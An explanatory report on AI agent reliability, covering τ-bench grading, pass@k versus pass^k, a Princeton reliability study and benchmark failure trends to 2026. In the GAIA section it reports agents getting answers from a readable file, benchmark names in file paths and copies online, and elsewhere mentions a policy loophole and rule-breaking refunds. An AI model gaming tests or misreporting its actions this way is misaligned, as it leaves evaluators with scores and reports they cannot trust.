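# How often AI agents fail, how that has changed, and why reliability has lagged behind capability

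## What counts as a failure, and how does reliability differ from capability?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and acting on the results. For example, a chatbot can explain an airline's refund rules, while an agent can also cancel the booking and send the money back. An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time under test conditions, and this has grown quickly since 2024. Its reliability is how dependably it does those things when runs are repeated or conditions change, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Reliability seems to have grown more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from roughly two years of releases and found only small improvements in reliability but much larger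 gains in accuracy. How far to trust that finding, and how to interpret the many other figures on agent failures, depends a good deal on what each study counts as a failure.

### A refund request

Suppose a customer booked an economy seat three days ago, has changed her plans and wants a refund. Under the airline rules written for *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight, and business passengers may always cancel. An economy passenger otherwise needs travel insurance and a reason it covers, which must be health or weather. This customer has no insurance, so the agent should refuse her request and leave the booking unchanged.

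To reach that outcome, the agent has to ask for her user number, reservation number and reason for cancelling, look up the booking, and apply the right rule. The cancellation tool does not check the rules, so if the agent calls it when the rules forbid cancelling, the cancellation still goes through.

The model does this with the help of a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and lets it retry. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together. The same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

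τ-bench is a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks with a method of scoring them. Each task has set inputs and a set criterion of success, and the part that applies the criterion is the grader. In τ-bench a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final state of the database with the one correct state, and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. Both conditions must hold for the attempt to score 1; otherwise it scores 0. The wording of the conversation can vary freely. A courteous and accurate refusal still scores 0 if the agent has also cancelled the booking, and an agent that announces a refund it never made scores 0 as well.

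This makes scoring quick and objective, but a grader can be wrong in both directions. A failed task is strictly an attempt that did not satisfy the grader. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could skip the confirmation their rules require and still pass, because the database would look the same. Of the 40 failed retail attempts they read, 4 came from typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy. The attempt counted as a failure, although the customer would have been better off.

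### Three quantities called a failure rate

Benchmarks measure the task failure rate, which is the share of attempts that do not end in the required result. If the refund agent gets 50 of 1,000 conversations wrong, its task failure rate is 5% and its accuracy is 95%.

Company surveys often measure the share of organisations that had at least one failure. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had, within a year, seen an agent or other language-model feature pass those tests and then fail in front of customers. This is not the rate at which agents fail, because a company with one failure counts the same as a company with ten thousand.

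The share of companies reporting a failure also depends on how heavily they use their agents. If an agent gets one conversation in 1,000 wrong, at random, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the failure rate halves and the number of conversations doubles, the chance is still about 63%. The share of companies reporting a failure can therefore stay flat while the agents get better.

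Failure can also mean that a company abandons a project. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which covers AI projects in general, found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before they reached production. It also found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, a share of companies that is easily confused with the share of projects. The 54% in SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a software vendor's press release, is also a share of companies, so it doesn't show what share of projects they dropped. The reason given in SnapLogic's headline is unclear business value, which can end a project even if the agent does every task correctly.

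### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Because a language model's output varies from run to run, an agent can pass a task today and fail the identical task tomorrow. Testers deal with this by running each task several times. Let n be the number of attempts at a task and c the number that succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Then:

accuracy = the average over tasks of c / n

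pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and its pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five tries and denies the same request on the other two. Say that approval is correct. Five attempts make ten possible pairs. In three of those pairs both attempts succeed, so pass^2 for this task is 30%. In one pair both fail, so pass@2 is 90%. (Simply squaring the observed 60% would give 36%. With so few runs that shortcut comes out too high on average, which is why the formula counts pairs instead.)

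The older measure, pass@k, comes from research on code generation, where a single success is enough because a programmer can have a model write twenty versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for agents with τ-bench, arguing that a customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time. Their best agent in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

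*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to measure capability, accuracy to measure the expected result of a single run, and pass^3 to measure reliability. Pass^3 scores were between a third and a half of pass@3 scores.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Two refund agents could each be correct on 80% of attempts but fail in different ways. A fixed agent always fails the same fifth of tasks and succeeds on the rest, while a random agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

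| Number of attempts (k) | Fixed agent, pass^k | Random agent, pass^k | Fixed agent, pass@k | Random agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The random agent's pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The fixed agent's pass^8 is still 80%, because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. A benchmark that runs each task once and reports accuracy cannot distinguish the two agents.

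An airline could work around the fixed agent's failures. If the agent fails whenever a customer has already flown part of the trip, the airline's testers can notice the pattern, send those requests to a human clerk, and leave the agent the remaining four fifths, where it makes no mistakes. They can also look for the bug, since it appears every time they test such a request. The random agent can fail on any request, so the airline has no particular group to hold back. A task that passed in testing has a one in five chance of failing with a real customer, and two customers in identical circumstances may get different answers, which Rabanser and colleagues point out is a reputational and possibly a legal problem for the airline.

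This advantage depends on recognising the failing fifth of requests in advance. If those requests have nothing visible in common, the airline can't route them elsewhere, even though it knows they exist. The random agent is better for jobs where a dependable check can spot a correct answer and a failed attempt does little harm, such as writing code with a good set of tests. Two tries raise its success rate to 96% and four to nearly 100%, while the fixed agent gains nothing from trying again. Retrying doesn't suit refunds, because the agent has already cancelled the booking by the time anyone checks.

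Real agents fall between these extremes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an agent that passes 81.6% of τ²-bench's retail tasks on one attempt but only 56.1% on all four. The second figure would be about 44% if failures were purely random, and 81.6% if the same tasks failed every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once over repeated runs passed every time. The median task's score barely changed between runs, while the scores of a minority of tasks changed a great deal.

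Agents fall at different points between the extremes, so which one looks best can depend on the measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on accuracy, with 58.31%, and second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If it had failed at random, its pass^20 would have been close to zero, so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves nearly every time. It behaves much more like the fixed agent, and Kimi-K3 more like the random one. GPT-5.2, an older model in the same test, solved 44 tasks in all 20 runs, 77 in none, and the other 386 in only some.

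### Why pass^k is only part of reliability

Pass^k isn't enough to measure reliability on its own, because it also goes up when accuracy does. If the random agent's success rate rises from 80% to 95%, its pass^8 rises from 17% to 66%, although its failures are as unpredictable as before. Users benefit from a higher pass^k, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures have become easier to anticipate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) handles part of this problem by separating the variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks, which an overall average mixes together.

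Rabanser and colleagues go further and propose twelve metrics that they intend to be independent of accuracy. These cover reworded instructions, broken tools, the agent's stated confidence and the harm done when it breaks a rule, as well as repeated runs. In *New Paper*, a shorter account of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability their nature. They accept that the distinction is pointless for an agent with 100% accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Below that level, agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents illustrate.

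### When 90% is enough

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens after it makes a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 90% of refund decisions right and errs unpredictably on the rest. If it only drafts decisions and a clerk approves each one, a bad draft takes some of the clerk's time, but it affects the customer only when the clerk misses the error. A clerk who catches nine errors in ten reduces the share of wrong decisions to 1%. If the same agent acts alone on 1,000 requests a day, about 100 customers a day get the wrong result, and nothing indicates which customers they are.

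Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reads each suggestion before it takes effect. For agents that act alone where the stakes are high, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. That range is their judgement, not a measurement, and handling refunds probably requires less accuracy than running a power station. At 1,000 refund requests a day, 99.9% accuracy means about one wrong decision a day, and 99.999% means about one every hundred days.

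## Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy on the measures that Rabanser and colleagues devised. The final version of their study, the main source of the claim that agent reliability has stalled, covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Averaged over two benchmarks, the agents built on those models range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, where 1 is a perfect score. However, the overall reliability score is a poor guide to what has changed, because some of its components improved a great deal while others hardly moved or got worse, and because under its formula an agent can fail far less often while its score barely changes.

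### How the researchers tested the agents

The researchers, at Princeton University, chose two benchmarks that make different demands on an agent. The airline part of τ-bench gives the agent a small set of tools and a written policy. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. Six of the models came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. On each benchmark, all the models used the same scaffold.

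The protocol calls for five runs of every task under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of each word. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in parallel computation and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. The researchers warn that their results could overestimate the reliability of an agent that needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

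They then varied the tasks in three ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In another set of runs, they renamed the data fields and changed formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. In a third set, tool calls failed at random 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

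The twelve metrics fall into four dimensions, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
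| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
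| Predictability | Brier score | Closeness of confidence to the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that do occur |

The results are on a public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Three of the models listed there illustrate the range: Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024; GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, used here without extended reasoning; and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. The GAIA scores below come from Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for GAIA, and the τ-bench scores come from Princeton's entries *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

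| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Consistency, all | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Robustness, all | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
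| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

### Consistency

Let p be the share of a task's runs that succeed. In the final version of the study:

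outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

The two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes from one run to the next. One measures how much the frequency of each type of action differs between two runs. The other compares the sequence of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, an agent that processes purchases might charge the card before checking the stock on one run and after checking it on the next. Both purchases may go through, but an interruption halfway would leave them in different states, and an auditor would have two procedures to examine.

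Agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for mix and 0.53 for order. Its resource score was 0.61. This score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its average, so 0.61 means that cost and time typically varied by about half their average.

Between the oldest and newest models in the table, outcome consistency rose slightly on τ-bench and fell on GAIA. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.84 on GAIA ties for the best score of any agent, because it failed most of the questions every time. GPT-5.5 was right on GAIA nearly twice as often as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Accuracy alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's low consistency, since another agent with 54.7% accuracy on GAIA reached 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, which would make their runs vary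 more.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric is a ratio with a ceiling:

robustness = accuracy under the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, or 1 if that is lower

The robustness score is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains after a drop, so a fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does a fall from 20% to 18%. Claude 3 Haiku, which gets a fifth of its τ-bench attempts right, can therefore score 0.98 while GPT-5.5 scores 0.97, and neither has much room to improve on this measure.

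Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the surrounding software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all of them fail about 10.5% of the time, and the agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its calls. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.62 when this test was run on GAIA, while GPT-5.5 scored 1. The changes to data formats were also limited, and the researchers say these didn't include larger disruptions such as a new version of a tool's interface.

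Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly, especially on GAIA. Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy there and GPT-5.5 kept 91%, but the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy. According to the researchers, the benchmarks differ because a reworded refund request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search, and the error grows from there.

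### Predictability

For each attempt, let c be the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The three metrics are:

calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, after sorting attempts into groups of similar confidence

discrimination = the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure

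Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

The usual Brier score is an average error, so lower is better. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, as with their other metrics. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence doesn't differ between right and wrong answers.

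Calibration has improved more than any other reliability metric, but on τ-bench most of the gain may come from higher accuracy. An agent that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration score of 0.31 at 20.5% accuracy, 0.70 at 60.3% and 0.90 at 79.5%. The three models in the table, which have those accuracies, scored 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89, so their calibration could have improved because they stayed just as confident while their accuracy rose. Rabanser and colleagues describe severe overconfidence in every agent on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

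The improvement on GAIA is more convincing. GPT-5.2 answered a third of the questions correctly, so stating 90% confidence on every question would have given it a calibration score of only 0.43. It scored 0.81, which means it must have stated much lower confidence on many of them.

Discrimination rose on τ-bench, from 0.41 (worse than guessing) for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. It mostly fell on GAIA, where the three most accurate agents scored 0.57, 0.63 and 0.72, all below Claude 3 Haiku's 0.73. These agents can estimate their overall success rate better than older ones could, but they are no better at picking out which answers are wrong. An airline that wants to pass doubtful cases to a clerk needs an agent that can pick those out.

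These results all depend on the confidence an agent reports when asked. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that the wording of the question can affect the answer. The researchers chose this method because most users of commercial models can't see the models' internal probabilities. Their results therefore describe the confidence estimates an ordinary customer would get, which may be worse than the best available ones.

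### Safety

Safety here means obeying the rules of the task and doing little damage when breaking them. GPT-4o reads each transcript and looks for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount or access to an account without checking the customer's identity. It also grades their severity, which the researchers convert to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Then:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

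Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's violations were only a little milder than Claude 3 Haiku's, with an average severity of 0.60 against 0.70. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. On GAIA, nearly every agent scored close to 1, but its question-answering tasks offer few opportunities to break a rule.

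A tenfold fall in violations is a large improvement even if the judge makes some mistakes. The judge's error rate is unclear, according to the PREreview review, and someone has to establish that one language model can accurately grade the harm done by another. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to add measures that people have validated.

### The overall score

Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics as follows:

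consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resources) ÷ 3

predictability = Brier score

robustness = (faults + environment + prompt) ÷ 3

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

The trajectory figure is the average of its two metrics, so outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the total. If an agent went from succeeding half the time on every task to getting the same result on each task every time, and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by 0.11. Taking a different route to the right answer lowers an agent's score as much as getting a different answer.

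The researchers left safety out of the total because an average can hide rare disasters, and an agent that causes catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks shouldn't earn a high score for the other 99%. That is a sound reason to report safety separately, but leaving it out makes overall progress look smaller. With safety as a fourth equal part, the gain on τ-bench from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 would be 0.24 instead of 0.18.

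The equal weights are a default, and the researchers tell users to choose their own. According to the PREreview review, this advice is unhelpful without guidance on how to choose, since a bank would care far more about broken rules than about uneven running costs. The review also raises the possibility that some metrics are correlated, in which case the total would count the same property twice.

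Overall reliability rises with accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton University dashboard, the correlation between the two is about 0.92, and a 10-point increase in accuracy goes with an increase of about 0.026 in reliability. Roughly three quarters of that increase comes from the Brier score, as its formula would suggest. If an agent always states 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 20% to 80% lifts its Brier score from 0.35 to 0.83, even if it is no better at predicting its own mistakes. The Brier score therefore depends on accuracy, although the researchers intended it to be independent. Without that link, the gap between reliability and accuracy would look even wider.

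### How the result changed between versions

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models and 18 months of progress. The final version, which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, covers 15 models and about 24 months. The researchers kept nine of the original models, dropped five and added six, and their conclusion stayed the same.

They also corrected the outcome consistency formula after four readers reported an error. The original formula divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), the variance expected for a task with success rate p. But it calculated the variance between runs using the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which gives a result 25% too high for this purpose when there are five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the software raised those scores to zero. A task with four successes in five runs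 counted as no more consistent than one with three, and the overall score was just the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

The correction raises the scores. In Princeton University's March 2026 entry *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at greater length had an outcome consistency of 0.54, meaning that all five runs agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. Under the new formula, the same runs would score between 0.56 and 0.70. In their shorter account, Rabanser and colleagues gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range predates the correction, so it makes the agents look more erratic than the new formula does.

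The correction also changes what the metric means. If a task's success rate is p, the variance of its passes and failures is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by p(1 − p) would give the same score to every task with both passes and failures. The new formula, (2p − 1)², comes from dividing by one quarter instead, the largest variance such a task can have. The researchers had presented dividing by p(1 − p) as the step that separates consistency from capability, but the corrected score has no such adjustment and depends directly on each task's success rate.

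The third change was to GAIA. The researchers found that agents could get the answers by reading a file in a folder they had access to, by recognising the benchmark's name in file paths, or by visiting websites that host copies of it. They blocked all three routes. They also fixed faults that had lowered agents' scores, including missing software that had made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. An agent that looks up the answer will tend to be right every time, so the leaks could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy. GAIA scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

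On its dashboard, Princeton University describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's April 2026 model, as no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, this depends on which predecessor it is compared with. It scored 0.79, well above the 0.72 of GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, so Princeton is presumably comparing it with GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning.

### What a flat consistency score can hide

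If a later model raises an agent's chance of success on every task from 10% to 90%, the agent's failure rate falls ninefold. Its true outcome consistency stays the same, at (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 before and (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 after. At a 50% chance of success, its outcome consistency would be zero.

An agent that improves evenly from a low starting point therefore becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent. This may have happened to OpenAI's models on GAIA, where accuracy crossed 50%, rising from 33% with GPT-5.2 to 63% with GPT-5.5. Average accuracy can't show whether it did, because the consistency score depends on the success rate on each task. Rabanser and colleagues notice a related effect: some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they keep failing them.

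The dashboard's τ-bench figures for the three models in the table appear to come from three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol. Three runs of 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and the accuracies correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 would produce these accuracies. The consistency scores also fit three runs per task, if all three runs agreed on 19 tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, 20 for GPT-5.2 and 21 for GPT-5.5.

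From these numbers, Claude 3 Haiku must have solved between one and three of the 26 tasks every time and failed at least 16 every time. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 every time and failed two or three every time. Its pass^3 was therefore around 70%, compared with at most 12% for the older model. That would be a large gain in dependability to someone choosing an agent to handle refunds, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83, or two more tasks with the same outcome in every run.

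Using so few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If a task's true success rate is p, the measured consistency over k runs exceeds the true value by 4p(1 − p)/k on average. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of zero but would average 0.20 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because the outcomes of a few runs often match by chance. The bias also shrinks the measured differences in consistency between models, by a fifth with five runs and by a third with three.

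Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. By that definition, GPT-5.5 is much more reliable than Claude 3 Haiku because it fails less often. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition can't yet be applied to agents, since nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will receive or what conditions it will work under. That is true of agents in general use, but a benchmark fixes all three, so the falling failure rate on benchmarks is an improvement in reliability in the traditional sense.

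### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They grant this for an agent with perfect accuracy but consider that case almost irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true, since researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

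The second part of that reply is weaker than the first. Harder benchmarks ensure that researchers will always have failures to study, but they don't make real jobs harder, such as handling an airline's refund requests. An agent could become good enough for one job while still failing most of the newest benchmark. For high-stakes work, though, the researchers' threshold is at least 99.9%, and the most accurate agents in their study reached only 80%.

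Agents with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. Two agents on the Princeton University dashboard each average about 50% accuracy, but one scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and the other 0.67. The researchers add that an agent may do well on a benchmark's original wording but much worse on a paraphrase, which its accuracy wouldn't reveal.

They also concede, in their shorter account, that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their preprint results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

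On that view, progress in reliability means getting closer to a perfect reliability score. Averaged over both benchmarks, the distance from a perfect score fell by nearly half, from 0.31 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.16 for GPT-5.5, while the task failure rate fell by nearly two thirds, from 83% to 29%. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, so a comparison with a leading model from that year would probably show smaller gains in both measures.

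## Have failure rates on agent benchmarks fallen since 2024?

Failure rates have fallen on tests that stayed the same. In Princeton University's runs of τ-bench's airline tasks, a small model from March 2024 failed about 80% of the time, while a leading model from April 2026 failed about 20% of the time. But in the summer of 2026, trade publications reported that the best agents failed three out of four real job tasks on one test and more than 95% on another. Both tests are much harder than τ-bench, so comparing their results with the older figures can't show whether agents have improved.

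### The same tests over time

A comparison over time is fairest when the tasks, the grader and the scaffold all stay the same. The first two of the seven series in the table below, on τ-bench and GAIA, come from Princeton University's dashboard and meet that standard.

The Remote Labor Index is a set of about 250 freelance projects. Its scores come from Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) and, for the latest models, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested successive models in the same scaffolds on long professional tasks.

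AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows across 47 tools, such as customer records and calendars. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the grader checks the final state of those tools against fixed criteria. In Terminal-Bench, agents work by typing commands. The scores for both benchmarks come from OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result across effort levels (settings for how much a model reasons).

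| Benchmark | Scaffold | Model | Released or reported | Task failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton's, unchanged | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 79.5% |
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton's, unchanged | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 39.7% |
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton's, unchanged | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20.5% |
| GAIA | Princeton's, unchanged | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 87.1% |
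| GAIA | Princeton's, unchanged | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 66.8% |
| GAIA | Princeton's, unchanged | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 37.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Launch setup | Best agent at launch | Late 2025 | 97.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | CoWork | Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | 95.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Newer, stronger setup | Claude Fable 5 | Later in 2026 | 84.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 86.8% |
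| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 84.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 78.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 79.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 78.9% |
| AutomationBench | OpenAI's own setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 81.9% |
| AutomationBench | OpenAI's own setup | GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 58.6% |
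| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI's own setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI's own setup | GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 42.1% |

The failure rate fell in all seven series, but only the two Princeton series go back to 2024, and they start from a model that was small for its time. Failures fell by almost half on both benchmarks between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released four months apart. However, GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning, which probably lowered its scores.

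The smallest fall was in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, where the failure rate dropped by 0.6 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, the same change of model cut the failure rate on the same benchmark from 92.8% to 76.0%. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 did unusually badly in Codex, so the 16.8-point drop probably exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

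OpenAI also gives scores for the second version of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. On a subset of tasks that work without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. These scores include partial credit, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a failure rate. The newer model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for the older one.

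### Six flat months on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index provided some of the best evidence for a plateau until its scores jumped. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It uses real paid projects from platforms such as Upwork, in 23 sectors including architecture, video editing and game development. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI, gives the example of a window design that may look attractive but that a client won't pay for if the dimensions are wrong.

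When the benchmark launched in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By June 2026 the best score was 4.17%, and Sehwag told Human Resources Director that she didn't expect a rapid jump.

The Center for AI Safety then published results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. All three had stronger scaffolds than earlier entries, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, which suggests that the model made a large difference.

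The best agent at launch succeeded on roughly 6 of about 250 projects and the leader in June on roughly 10, so the apparent plateau was based on a difference of about 4 projects. Fable 5 succeeded on roughly 40.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of progress on a test this hard. The best agent's success rate rose more than sixfold, but its failure rate fell only about a seventh, from 97.5% to 84.2%. By contrast, an agent that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy halves its failure rate, although its accuracy has barely changed.

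### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has also tracked how its agents perform on work that its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, groups these tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
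|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
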